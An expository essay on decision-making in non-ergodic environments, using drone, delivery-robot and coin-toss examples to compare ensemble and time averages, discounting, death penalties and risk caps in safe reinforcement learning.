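# Decision-making in non-ergodic environments for agents that can die or lose integrity

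## Averages across many copies and averages over one life

Suppose a delivery drone has a 5% chance of crashing on each flight and can't be repaired after a crash. If 100 drones fly once each, 95 of them return on average. If one drone tries to fly 100 times, its chance of surviving every flight is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Both plans call for 100 flights at the same risk per flight, but the fleet completes 95 on average and the single drone about 19. The single drone completes fewer because its crash also prevents every flight that would have come after it.

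An environment is non-ergodic when the average outcome across many copies of an agent differs from the average outcome over one agent's life. Death, ruin and permanent damage are the clearest causes. Economists, statisticians and designers of learning machines have all encountered this problem, mostly in different contexts and using different terms, and they disagree about how much it should change the theory of rational choice.

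Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, makes the same contrast with gamblers in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). When 100 people visit a casino, the ruin of the 28th does not affect the 29th, so their average result gives a fair estimate of the casino's edge. One person who goes every day and loses everything on day 28 cannot play on day 29. Taleb advises judging a risk by how much repeated exposure to it shortens a life. Crash risks of 5% and 1% look close on any single flight (95 safe returns in 100 against 99), but the drone lasts 20 flights on average at 5% and 100 at 1%, counting the flight on which it crashes.

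### The two averages

An ensemble average is the average of a quantity over many copies of a process at one moment. A time average is the average of the quantity along one history of the process as that history grows longer. *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia* (2022) defines both as limits. If xᵢ(t) is the value of the quantity in copy i at time t, then:

- ensemble average at time t = [x₁(t) + x₂(t) + … + xₙ(t)] / n, as the number of copies n grows without limit
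- time average for copy i = [xᵢ(1) + xᵢ(2) + … + xᵢ(T)] / T, as the length of the history T grows without limit

The drone earns 1 for each scheduled flight it completes and 0 for each one it does not, including every flight after a crash. The ensemble average is then 0.95 on the first flight, about 0.90 on the second and 0.95^t on flight number t. The long-run time average along any one history is 0 with probability one, because the drone eventually crashes and earns 0 on every later flight. The ensemble average also approaches 0 as t grows, so the two averages differ at every finite t and are equal only in the limit, which matters for the formal conditions under which rewards count as ergodic.

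An ergodic quantity is one whose time average equals its ensemble average. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) requires that the expected value stay constant over time and that the average along a single history converge to that constant with probability one. The drone's reward fails the first requirement. If a workshop repaired every crashed drone before its next scheduled flight, the expected reward would be 0.95 on every flight, and a single drone flying for years would complete about 95% of its flights. The reward would then be ergodic, even though the chance of a crash on each flight would be the same.

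The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its expected utility is the average, weighted the same way, of the values the agent assigns to those outcomes, which need not be proportional to money or reward. A firm that would have to close if it lost its only drone can therefore count a crash as far worse than a missed delivery, and refuse a flight with a positive expected profit while still choosing by expected utility. But using utility instead of money does not by itself make the average across many copies agree with the average over one life. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes a gambler whose utility is not ergodic. Average utility rises across infinitely many independent gamblers, but that average does not show what happens to a single gambler who keeps playing.

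### The drone as a decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The drone needs only two states:

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | Fly | 95%: ready again, reward 1. 5%: crashed, reward 0 |
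| Ready | Wait | Ready again, reward 0 |
| Crashed | Any | Crashed, reward 0 |

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "always fly" or "always wait". "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A drone therefore has the same 5% chance of crashing on its 90th flight as on its first, and a modeller who thinks wear matters has to include it in the state. "Crashed" is an absorbing state, which means that no action can leave it. The 5% is the hazard, the probability of entering an absorbing state in one step, given survival so far.

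Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, a set of simulated robot tasks, write the probability of having avoided every absorbing state as the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…, where h₁ is the hazard at the first step, h₂ at the second, and so on. If the hazard never falls below some fixed positive number, this probability shrinks to zero as the steps continue. But if the drone's hazard halved after every flight, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, the drone would have about a 90% chance of flying forever.

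Engineers often train robots in episodes, resetting them after a set number of steps, and this hides the problem. If the drone is reset after every 10 flights, the chance that it has crashed by the end of an episode is 1 − 0.95^10, about 40%, however long training lasts. A drone in service is never reset, so the chance that it has crashed keeps rising as it flies. Shaik and Venkataraman measured the difference with a simulated robot arm that learned to move objects around a table. As they shifted the goals towards the table's edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95% for agents without resets and stayed at zero for agents with them.

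That result alone could simply mean that tasks near an edge are harder, so Shaik and Venkataraman also built a version with a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended in an unrecoverable state. The shelf lets the arm recover from its failures, as the workshop does for the drone. This is good evidence that the losses occurred because drops were permanent, not because the arm was clumsy.

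### Two meanings of "ergodic"

The word "ergodic" comes from statistical physics. In *On the Properties of Monocyclic Systems, and others related to them* (1884, translated 2019), Boltzmann used "Ergode" for a collection of very many independent copies of one mechanical system, all with the same energy. According to Gallavotti's *Ergodicity, ensembles, irreversibility in Boltzmann and beyond* (1994), Boltzmann also argued that a single system eventually passes through every state its energy allows. This would allow an average over many copies to replace an average over a long observation of one.

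That argument contains two ideas, equal averages and access to every state, and later writers have used "ergodic" for each separately. Peters and Gell-Mann use it to mean equal averages, while in much of machine learning it means access to every state. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if a suitable policy leads from any state to any other, or informally if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Their example of a robot helicopter lacks this property because the helicopter cannot recover from a crash. They point out that almost all methods for exploring an unknown environment assume this property as a harmless technicality, and that the methods lose their guarantees where it fails.

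Definitions of the second kind also differ in strength. Marcus Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, requires only that some policy visit every state infinitely often. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2019) requires that every fixed policy lead from any state to any other, without settling into a regular cycle. The drone with a workshop meets Hutter's definition, because "always fly" takes it through both the ready state and the workshop again and again, but it fails the stricter one, because under "always wait" it never reaches the workshop. The property that Moldovan and Abbeel describe is less ambiguously called "communicating". *Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the textbook result that in every communicating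 MDP at least one policy produces an ergodic chain of states, and that choosing actions at random does so too.

Equal averages and a communicating environment often occur together, but neither guarantees the other. If the original drone, which has no workshop, always waits, its reward is 0 in every copy and at every moment, so the two averages are equal. Yet its environment is not communicating, because no action leads out of the "crashed" state. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) note in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that constant rewards are trivially ergodic.

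Two depots connected by a perfectly safe route illustrate the opposite case. Each drone at one depot has a parcel to deliver every day, while drones at the other have none. Half the drones start at each depot, and the policy is to stay there. The environment is communicating because a drone could move to the other depot at any time. The ensemble average is half a parcel a day, but each drone's time average is either 1 or 0. Calling an environment "ergodic" is therefore of little use to a designer unless the writer specifies which property is meant and, if it is equal averages, which quantity and policy they apply to.

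### Losing integrity before the crash

An agent can pass the point of no return while it still seems to work, which makes this loss harder to recognise than a crash. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) offer terms for this in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, as part of their argument that mortality gives an agent reason to keep its options open.

Their terminal state is an absorbing state defined relative to the agent. If a delivery drone sinks, its owner may replace it the next day and keep the service running, but the state is still terminal for the drone that sank. Integrity is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states. The agent has lost it once such a state becomes inevitable, even if the agent has not yet reached that state.

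Suppose a battery fault leaves a drone with enough charge to fly 10 km, and the only landing site is 8 km behind it. If the drone turns round immediately, it lands with 2 km of charge to spare. If it first flies on for 1 km, it has just enough charge to fly the 9 km back. If it goes any further, it can no longer reach the site. At 40 km an hour, it can still fly for about 13 minutes, steering properly, filming the ground and collecting any reward its designers have attached to filming, but it has already lost its integrity. A reward that changes only on impact changes about 13 minutes after that loss, when no decision can help.

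In their main text, Christov-Moore and colleagues treat integrity as lost when the agent will reach the terminal state regardless of its current policy, but their glossary ties integrity to the present condition of the agent's sensors, actuators and policy. These definitions differ for the drone in its first kilometre after the fault, under an autopilot that will never turn back. It still has its integrity under the main text's definition, because a different policy would save it, but has arguably already lost it under the glossary's. The main text's definition seems more useful to anyone who has yet to choose a policy, since it concerns what the agent could still do.

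Health is the likelihood that the agent will keep its integrity over a stated period. If the drone has a steady hazard of 5% per flight and crashes are the only danger, its health is 95% over one flight, 60% over ten and 0.6% over a hundred. Vulnerability is the extent to which changes in the agent's sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely. Two equally healthy drones can differ in vulnerability. If a chipped rotor raises one drone's hazard from 5% to 10%, its health over ten flights drops from 60% to 35%. If the other drone carries a spare rotor and the same damage raises its hazard only to 6%, its health over ten flights drops to 54%.

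Christov-Moore and colleagues also treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, proportional to the time and energy needed to undo a change. For a drone, recharging an empty battery takes an hour, and repairing a bent arm takes perhaps a day. A terminal state is at the far end of this scale, and no reasonable amount of time or energy brings the agent back from it. They call an environment non-ergodic if some states can't be reached from others, however much time is allowed. This is the access sense of the word, not the one about averages.

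### The question of what to maximise

Peters and Gell-Mann see two good reasons to care about an expected value. It can matter to a member of a large group that pools its resources, and it describes what happens to an individual over time if the quantity is ergodic. Neither reason applies to a lone drone that can crash permanently. Expected utility theorists can answer that they average over one agent's possible futures, weighted by probability and including those cut short by a crash, so they don't need actual copies of the agent.

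In an example from Baumann and colleagues, the better of two routes depends on what one averages. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, less one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot for good. The detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route yields about 89 points per trip on average and the detour 80, so an agent that maximises the expected reward of a single trip goes through the crowd. Over an endless series of trips, the time average is 80 points a trip for the detour and 0 for the direct route. The detour also has the higher expected total over a whole career. If the robot always goes direct, its expected total never passes 8,910 points, and the detour is ahead from the 23rd trip onwards.

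Unlike the robot, the drone has no safe option that earns reward, so the time average is a poor guide. "Always fly" completes 19 flights on average before the crash and "always wait" completes none, but both have a time average of 0. Expected total reward is higher for flying, and would still be higher if each flight had a 50% chance of a crash, even though the drone would then complete only one flight on average. Which average, if any, should an agent maximise when it can die or lose its integrity?

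## Checking whether an average can be trusted

A designer does not need to choose between the ensemble average and the time average of a reward if the two are equal under every available policy. Four things can make them differ: a state from which the agent cannot return, gains and losses that multiply what the agent already has, a starting point or early event that confines the agent to one region of its environment, and rules that drift over time.

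### When the two averages must agree

In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann and colleagues define a strong and a weaker form of ergodic rewards. The reward at step t under a fixed policy is r(t), and its ensemble average is E[r(t)].

- Reward ergodicity (the strong form): with probability one, E[r(t)] at every step t equals the time average along every history.
- Asymptotic reward ergodicity: with probability one, E[r(t)] approaches the time average along every history as t grows.

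Suppose a drone flies once a day, earns a reward of 1 for each flight it completes, and has a 5% chance of crashing, which puts it in a workshop for the next day. If every drone starts ready to fly, the expected reward is 0.95 on the first day, 0.9025 on the second and 0.9049 on the third, then settles at 19/21, or about 0.905. Each drone also completes about 0.905 flights a day in the long run. These rewards are asymptotically ergodic, but the strong form fails because the first day's average is higher than the long-run average. If 20 of every 21 drones start ready and the other starts in the workshop, those proportions never change, so the expected reward is about 0.905 from the first day and the strong form holds.

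Baumann and colleagues prove a theorem for each form, and both theorems assume finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and rewards that depend only on the current action and transition. A recurrent class is a set of states that the agent never leaves once inside and keeps revisiting. If a policy produces exactly one recurrent class and the process is aperiodic, meaning that the agent is not locked into a regular cycle, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic from any starting state. Wherever the copies start, the share of them in each state settles at a fixed value, and a single history spends the same share of its time in that state. Together these shares make up the stationary distribution. The strong form holds if, in addition, the agent can get from any state to any other and its starting state is drawn at random from the stationary distribution.

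The condition about cycles rules out a drone that flies one day and charges the next. If all the drones start charged, the fleet's average alternates between 1 and 0, while each drone's time average is one half. Such cycles rarely cause trouble in practice. If charging sometimes takes an extra day, the drones no longer all fly on the same days, and the fleet's average settles to a steady value.

The conditions in both theorems are sufficient but not necessary. A task that fails a check may still have ergodic rewards, as it does when the drone always waits, but the designer can't assume it will.

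### Is there a state with no way back?

The original drone has no workshop, so it can't return from "crashed" to "ready" and fails the strong form. Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity. But their theorem on the asymptotic form requires only a single recurrent class, and under "always fly" the crashed state is that class. Every drone eventually crashes, both averages go to 0, and the rewards are asymptotically ergodic. A designer who checked only the asymptotic form would approve a task in which every agent dies, because that form leaves out everything that happens before the long run, including all the deliveries.

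Asymptotic ergodicity fails if death is possible but not certain. Suppose a drone must cross a mountain pass once, with a 5% chance of crashing, to reach a valley where it can safely make one delivery a day. The drone's possible states then include two recurrent classes, crashed and in the valley. The ensemble average settles at 0.95 deliveries a day, but a drone's time average is 1 if it reaches the valley and 0 if it crashes. If every flight carried the same 5% risk, every drone would eventually crash and both averages would fall to 0, so asymptotic ergodicity would hold.

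The check therefore has to cover each state that a policy might reach, not only the long-run averages. A common textbook definition of ergodicity requires a single recurrent class under every fixed policy, which Baumann and colleagues consider too restrictive. They argue that the best policy has ergodic rewards if the agent can get from any state to the recurrent class where that policy operates. A drone in a workshop meets this condition because it can return to service, unlike a wrecked one.

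### Do gains and losses multiply?

An agent can also face diverging averages without any risk of death. In a coin toss that the physicist Ole Peters uses to illustrate the problem, a player's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. The coin is fair, and the player stakes everything in every round. (How much a player should stake, given the choice, is a separate question.)

A player who starts with $100 has $150 after heads or $60 after tails, an average of $105. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. They average $110.25, but three of the four are losses. The mean grows by 5% a round because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. Over many rounds, a player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5.1% a round.

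| After 100 rounds | Calculation | Multiple of starting wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05^100 | about 131 |
| Median (50 heads) | 1.5^50 × 0.6^50 | about 0.005 |
| Player with 55 heads | 1.5^55 × 0.6^45 | about 0.50 |
| Player with 56 heads | 1.5^56 × 0.6^44 | about 1.26 |

A player therefore needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and about 13.6% of players get them. Most of these winners contribute little to the mean. About half of it comes from the roughly 6 in a million players who get 72 heads or more and finish with at least 2.9 million times their starting wealth. Replacing a tail with a head multiplies final wealth by 2.5, and up to about 71 heads, this increase more than offsets the lower probability of getting the extra head.

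*Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page from Clark University, gives the general rule. If each round multiplies a quantity by x with probability p and by y with probability q, its mean after N rounds is (px + qy)^N, while its most probable value is (x^p × y^q)^N. If doubling and halving are equally likely, the mean grows by 25% a round and the most probable value stays the same.

The theorems do not apply to the coin toss as it stands, because the reward in each round depends on wealth, which depends on all the earlier rewards. A designer can fix this by making wealth part of the state. The process is then Markov, because the next reward depends only on current wealth and the next toss. For example, a player with $90 will either gain $45 or lose $36, whether the earlier tosses were heads then tails or tails then heads.

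The wealth process is still not stationary, because its distribution never settles. *Phenomenology of stochastic exponential growth* (2017) describes how, in a continuous version of such a process, the distribution crowds ever closer to zero while its variance increases without limit, even after wealth is divided by its mean to remove the overall growth. In the coin toss, the variance of this ratio is about 0.18 after one round and 21 million after 100. The number of possible wealth levels is also unlimited, whereas the theorems assume finitely many states. Baumann and colleagues contrast a controller that holds the water in a tank near a set level with a robot that has to travel as far as possible. Successful control brings the water level to a stationary distribution, while the robot succeeds by continually increasing its distance.

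The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic in this game. Its average across players equals its average along one player's history, as Peters and Gell-Mann show for games of this kind. The natural logarithm rises by 0.405 on heads and falls by 0.511 on tails, whatever the player's wealth, so its average change is −0.053 a round. This average is the player's growth rate and corresponds to the typical loss of 5.1%.

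### Does the start or an early event decide the region?

The two depots in the previous section, one busy and one idle, fail this check when the policy is to stay put, because there is more than one recurrent class and which one a drone occupies depends on where it starts.

Chance can also make the assignment after the start. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers choose one side, the better it is for the next driver to choose it too. A few early accidents of timing, such as a dog in the road, can tip everyone towards the left or the right, and later events don't average out their effect. Arthur calls an outcome ergodic if different sequences of small events almost certainly lead to the same result, so the outcome on the island is not ergodic.

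Arthur's formal model has two technologies and two equally common types of buyer, each naturally preferring a different technology. If a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, any lead tends to shrink and the market shares converge to a predictable split. If it becomes more attractive, then once one technology has a large enough lead, even buyers who naturally prefer the other choose it, and the market locks in. Buyers are rational and well informed in both cases, but in the locked-in market they may end up with the worse technology.

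This failure is hard to detect from one agent's records. A drone at the busy depot delivers a parcel every day, and its records look stable however long they run. Only comparing several copies reveals the split between regions. Once the designer knows which region an agent is in, an average over copies in that region may again be a good guide. Baumann and colleagues recommend learning a policy for the agent's actual region, since a policy that does best on a mix of regions may suit none of them.

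### Do the rules drift?

Suppose a workshop repairs a drone overnight after each crash, but new cranes go up along its route each year. The drone completes 95% of its flights in the first year, 90% in the second and 85% in the third. Its average to date is 90%, which overstates its current success rate and, if the building continues, will overstate its future rate by even more. Relying on the average assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed, but here they change. A longer record does not help, because the extra data come from conditions that no longer hold.

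The environment may also appear to drift when its rules are fixed. If several drones learn to bid for the same parcels, a bid that won last month can lose this month because the other drones have changed their policies, even though the auction is the same. An environment can also appear to drift if it is too complex for the agent to model.

Drift can leave an agent with no long-run average. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) counts a process as non-ergodic if its time average has no limit or has a limit that differs from the expected value. For example, a drone might have work for 1 day, none for 2, work for 4, none for 8 and so on, with each spell twice as long as the last. The share of days on which it has had work will swing between about one third and two thirds forever.

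Stable rules are not enough to make an average trustworthy, however. Peters (2012) observes in the lecture slides *Time, for a change* that economists use "ergodic" to mean that the laws of a process do not change. The coin toss fits that definition because the coin and the payoffs are the same in every round, yet its two averages move in opposite directions.

### What a simulation can miss

Designers often can't calculate these averages exactly, so they estimate them by simulation. A finite simulation tends to miss rare events, and in the coin toss the mean depends heavily on rare wins.

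In *Ergodicity economics a primer*, Collins simulated 10,000 players who each started with $100. After 100 rounds, the median player had $0.52 and 86% had lost money, much as the calculation predicts. The sample mean was $16,697, somewhat above the expected value of about $13,150, but one player held about $117 million, or 70% of all the money. Without that player, the mean would have been about $5,000. A player needs 71 heads to win that much, and only about one in seven simulations of 10,000 players would include anyone with at least that many. After 1,000 rounds, the expected value is about $1.5 × 10²³, but the sample mean was $24.

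*The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) estimates that, in a continuous version of the game, the mean wealth of N players follows the expected value until about time 2 ln(N)/σ², where σ² is the variance of the change in log wealth per unit of time. After that, the mean depends mostly on the luckiest player's wealth. The coin toss has a σ² of about 0.21 per round, so by this estimate the mean of 10,000 players follows the expected value for about 88 rounds, and the mean of 100 million players for only about 175. *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (Peters and Klein, 2012) proves that the mean of any finite group eventually grows or shrinks at the same rate as one player's wealth, so adding players delays the divergence from the expected value but does not prevent it.

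A learning program may be trained on rare wins that don't occur when it is tested. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained a standard program to choose what share of its wealth to bet on the coin, starting from 100. It learned a risky policy, whose mean final wealth over 100 test runs of 1,000 rounds was 115 and whose median was 0.00025. A more cautious policy, which the program learned from changes in log wealth, had a mean of 15,883 over 100 runs. The cautious policy therefore seemed better even on the mean, which the risky policy was trained to maximise. Over a million runs, however, the risky policy's mean was about 48,010. The program had presumably learned to bet heavily because its 100,000 training episodes included a few enormous wins.

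Rare deaths distort an estimate in the other direction, by making a policy look better than it is. If a drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal crash on each flight, it has about a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 flights without one, but a less than 1% chance of surviving 5,000 flights. Passing the test is weak evidence even against a 3% risk per flight, because a drone that dangerous would still pass about one time in 20. Ruling out a 1 in 1,000 risk with the same confidence takes about 3,000 flights without a crash. The flight log of a drone still in service can't show that the risk is low, because it would contain no fatal crash even if the risk were high.

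A single number for how far a task departs from ergodicity would be useful, but Baumann and colleagues list a principled measure for learning tasks as an open problem. Physicists have an "ergodicity breaking parameter", which *Ergodic properties of occupation times in heterogeneous media* (2025) applies to randomly moving particles. It is the variance of the time averages across many long histories, divided by the square of their mean, and it is zero if every history has the same nonzero time average. It equals 1 for the two depots but only about 0.05 for the mountain pass, although one drone in 20 is lost for good there. It is undefined for the original drone under "always fly", because every time average is 0 and so is their mean.

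## Putting death into the calculation

In the delivery-robot example of Baumann and colleagues, the direct route earns about 89 points per trip, compared with 80 for the detour. Its lead is proportionally larger per step, at about 8.9 points compared with 4, because a direct trip takes 10 steps and a detour takes 20. Neither comparison includes the trips a robot can no longer make after someone in the crowd destroys it.

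The direct route earns an expected 89.1 points on the first trip, and the robot reaches each later trip only 99% as often as the one before, so the route's expected total can't exceed 89.1/0.01, or 8,910 points. The detour's total grows by 4 points a step without limit.

| Steps of service | Expected total, direct | Chance of surviving, direct | Total, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 852 | 90% | 400 |
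| 1,000 | 5,649 | 37% | 4,000 |
| 1,900 | 7,590 | 15% | 7,600 |
| 5,000 | 8,851 | 0.7% | 20,000 |

The detour overtakes the direct route after about 1,900 steps. This is later than one would expect from counting trips, because the robot can make two direct trips in the time of one detour. The mistake is therefore to average over single trips when the robot has a long career, and defenders of expected utility can fairly say that their theory doesn't require this.

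### How far ahead to look

A designer who knows that the robot will retire after exactly 1,000 steps can find the best plan by working backwards from the end. Replacing one detour with two direct trips adds about 97 points but reduces expected later reward by 2%, so the detour is better only while expected later reward is above about 4,890 points. The best plan is 10 detours followed by 80 direct trips, which gives an expected total of 5,723 points and a 45% chance of reaching retirement.

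*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) compares such end-of-life choices to a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds. The late risks are reasonable if the robot will be scrapped at step 1,000. But if the designer picked 1,000 only to keep the computation short, the robot is risking years of service that the sum leaves out.

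Maximising the long-run average reward per step avoids the need to choose an end date, and it favours the detour. But this average can fail to rank the options, as it did for the drone that could only fly or wait. If the detour had a one-in-a-million risk per trip, its expected lifetime total would be about 80 million points, against 8,910 for the direct route, yet both long-run averages would be 0. Dewanto and Gallagher find the same problem wherever every policy ends in an absorbing state with no reward. Baumann and colleagues note that average-reward learning still takes an expectation across histories, so it would not protect a player in the coin toss, where wealth multiplies.

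### Discounting as a chance of ending

Most learning programs use a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which they multiply rewards for each step of delay. A common choice is 0.99. If the robot counts each trip's reward at the start of the trip, the two routes are worth:

- direct: 89.1 / (1 − 0.99 × γ¹⁰), or 851 points at γ = 0.99
- detour: 80 / (1 − γ²⁰), or 439 points at γ = 0.99

The robot therefore takes the route that will almost certainly destroy it, even though the calculation includes every trip it might make and the correct risk on each.

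Discounting is formally the same as a constant chance of ending. Suppose a robot's service stopped at random with probability 1 − γ on every step. The probability that it was still running after t steps would be γ^t, which is also the discount weight on a reward t steps away. Moldovan and Abbeel use this equivalence by multiplying every transition probability by γ and sending the remaining probability to an absorbing "end" state. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) writes the discount factor as γ = e^(−λ), where λ is a known and constant hazard rate.

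At γ = 0.99, the robot plans as if it had a 1% chance of ending on every step, whatever it does. That adds up to a 9.6% chance during a direct trip and 18.2% during a detour. Including the real danger in the crowd raises the chance for the direct trip only to 10.5%, so the robot treats the detour as more dangerous because it takes longer.

*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) gives the effective horizon of a discounted agent as 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps here. The robot switches to the detour at a γ of about 0.9992, a horizon of roughly 1,200 steps. At 0.999, the direct route still scores higher, with 4,487 points against 4,038 for the detour. Dewanto and Gallagher describe such a threshold as a critical discount factor, above which the best policy no longer changes. A finite MDP always has one, but it is hard to find in advance,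 and a γ close to 1 slows learning.

A discount factor describes some real dangers, such as a storm or an owner who may switch the robot off. Dewanto and Gallagher note that it fits badly when the chance of ending depends on the agent's state or actions, as it does in the crowd. Baumann and colleagues leave open how to properly treat discounting in non-ergodic problems.

### A price on death

A designer who wants to keep γ = 0.99 can subtract a penalty when the robot dies. A penalty of P points lowers the expected reward of a direct trip by 0.01P. If the robot counts both rewards and penalty at the start of the trip, the detour is better once P exceeds about 4,300. If it counts both at the end, this threshold rises to about 4,750. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the threshold to about 890.

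The same penalty can take other forms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) applies a penalty at every step after a failure, for ever. At γ = 0.99, an endless penalty of 43 points a step has a discounted total of 4,300 points. A bonus of 43 points for every step the robot stays alive has the same effect, because death then ends a stream of bonuses with that total. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a constant reward of this kind adds exactly one term to the objective, proportional to the probability of surviving to a random end date. The bonus the robot needs is more than ten times what it earns by delivering parcels on the detour, so a future worth 100 steps has little weight by itself.

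Discounting weakens a penalty that arrives long after the fatal decision. In the first section, a drone with a failing battery flew on for about 13 minutes after it could no longer reach a landing site. If its discount factor is 0.99 per second, a penalty of 4,300 points at impact is worth 1.7 points when the drone passes the point of no return. The penalty would have to be about 2,500 times as large to be worth 4,300 points at that moment.

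*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) analyses this effect for systems without randomness. The paper proves that some finite penalty keeps the agent safe wherever safety is possible, provided the time between the point of no return and the failure has an upper limit. The penalty its formula requires grows exponentially with the ratio of that time to the agent's planning horizon. In theory, any larger penalty works equally well.

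In practice, a very large penalty can slow learning. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) trained a program to cross a small grid with a lava square, where a quarter of its moves were random. With small penalties it kept falling into the lava, and with large ones it took longer to learn. They propose a penalty of (R_max − R_min) × D/C, where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step, D is the longest expected time to reach any ending, and C measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending.

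For a single trip by the delivery robot, this gives 100 × 20/0.01 = 200,000 points, although 910 would be enough to make it take the detour. The number is so large because the formula has to work for any task with rewards in the same range. A designer who knows the task can use a much smaller number.

### An infinite price

Some designers prefer not to assign death a number. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state the alternative as an axiom, "Safety First", under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe one. An agent that satisfies the axiom compares prospects by their probability of safety and uses reward only to break ties. This is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary.

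No single number can represent such preferences. Under the continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is infinitely bad, no such gamble exists. Shakerinava and colleagues show that most of the theory still holds without continuity when preferences are represented by a pair of numbers instead of one.

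But exact ties are rare. Suppose the detour has a risk of 1 in a million, and a third route takes 90 steps, earns 10 points and has a risk of 0.9 in a million. Under an infinite penalty, the robot takes the third route and gives up 70 points to avoid a risk of 1 in 10 million. With a penalty of 4,300 points, that difference in risk would be worth 0.0004 points. If the robot is slightly safer in its garage than on any road, it never makes a delivery. If the robot operates forever, the order fails in the opposite way. Every route with a constant hazard then has a survival probability of 0, so a risk of 1% ties with a risk of 1 in a million.

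The philosopher Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises this problem for every theory that gives some reasons infinite weight. If the weight applies whenever the probability of harm is above zero, the theory is absurdly demanding, since almost every action has some chance of causing almost any harm. If it applies only when the harm is certain, it almost never matters. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) replies that such priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky cases, and Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, extends decision theory to accommodate them. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend the lexical order only where nobody would accept a trade between the two goals, and they concede that such cases may be uncommon. Giving death a finite weight is easier to defend for a robot that has to go out to do its job.

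### A cap on the probability of death

Huemer's remaining option is a threshold below which an agent may weigh a risk against its benefits. This is also flawed, because the verdict depends on whether the agent judges its trips separately or together. With a limit of 1.5% per decision, a direct trip with a 1% risk is permissible, but two considered together exceed the limit at 1.99%. If the robot judges each trip separately, it can make 100 permissible trips and have a 63% chance of dying on one of them.

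The natural fix is to apply the limit to a whole period. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes such limits on deaths in intensive care and on blackouts in power grids. If the robot must have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, its average hazard can be no more than about 0.00001 a step. A direct trip has a hazard of 0.001 a step, 100 times that average, so one such trip uses up all the risk allowed for the 1,000 steps.

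Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies under limits that apply over a whole period, including limits on the probability of a collision. They transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without retraining. Their theory bounds how far a policy can exceed its limit during training, but they acknowledge that the practical version did not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

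The best policy under a cap may have to be random. If the delivery robot must follow a fixed plan for its 1,000 steps, its best plan is 49 detours and one direct trip, for an expected total of 4,009 points. If it instead tosses a coin after the 49th detour, making two direct trips on heads or one last detour on tails, the expected total rises to 4,049 and the overall risk stays just under 1%. No penalty reliably produces this behaviour. As Massiani and colleagues explain, a penalty that makes the agent indifferent between safe and unsafe actions also makes it indifferent between all mixtures of them, including always taking the unsafe one.

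The table compares the objectives for a robot that turns out to serve for 1,000 steps. The agents that use discounting or a long-run average make their plans as if service had no end.

| Objective | Plan | Expected points | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per trip, or γ = 0.99 without a penalty | 100 direct trips | 5,649 | 37% |
| Expected total over 1,000 steps | 10 detours, then 80 direct trips | 5,723 | 45% |
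| The same total, with at most a 1% risk of death | 49 detours, then a coin toss | 4,049 | 99% |
| Long-run average, a penalty above 4,300 at γ = 0.99, or an infinite penalty | 50 detours | 4,000 | 100% |

Moving from the second row to the third loses about 1,670 points and raises the chance of survival by 54 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the robot's value after step 1,000, which the designer must judge when using a cap.

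A cap on the probability of death must also specify the period it covers. A robot that just meets the 99% survival requirement in each successive block of 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 steps and a 37% chance of surviving 100,000.

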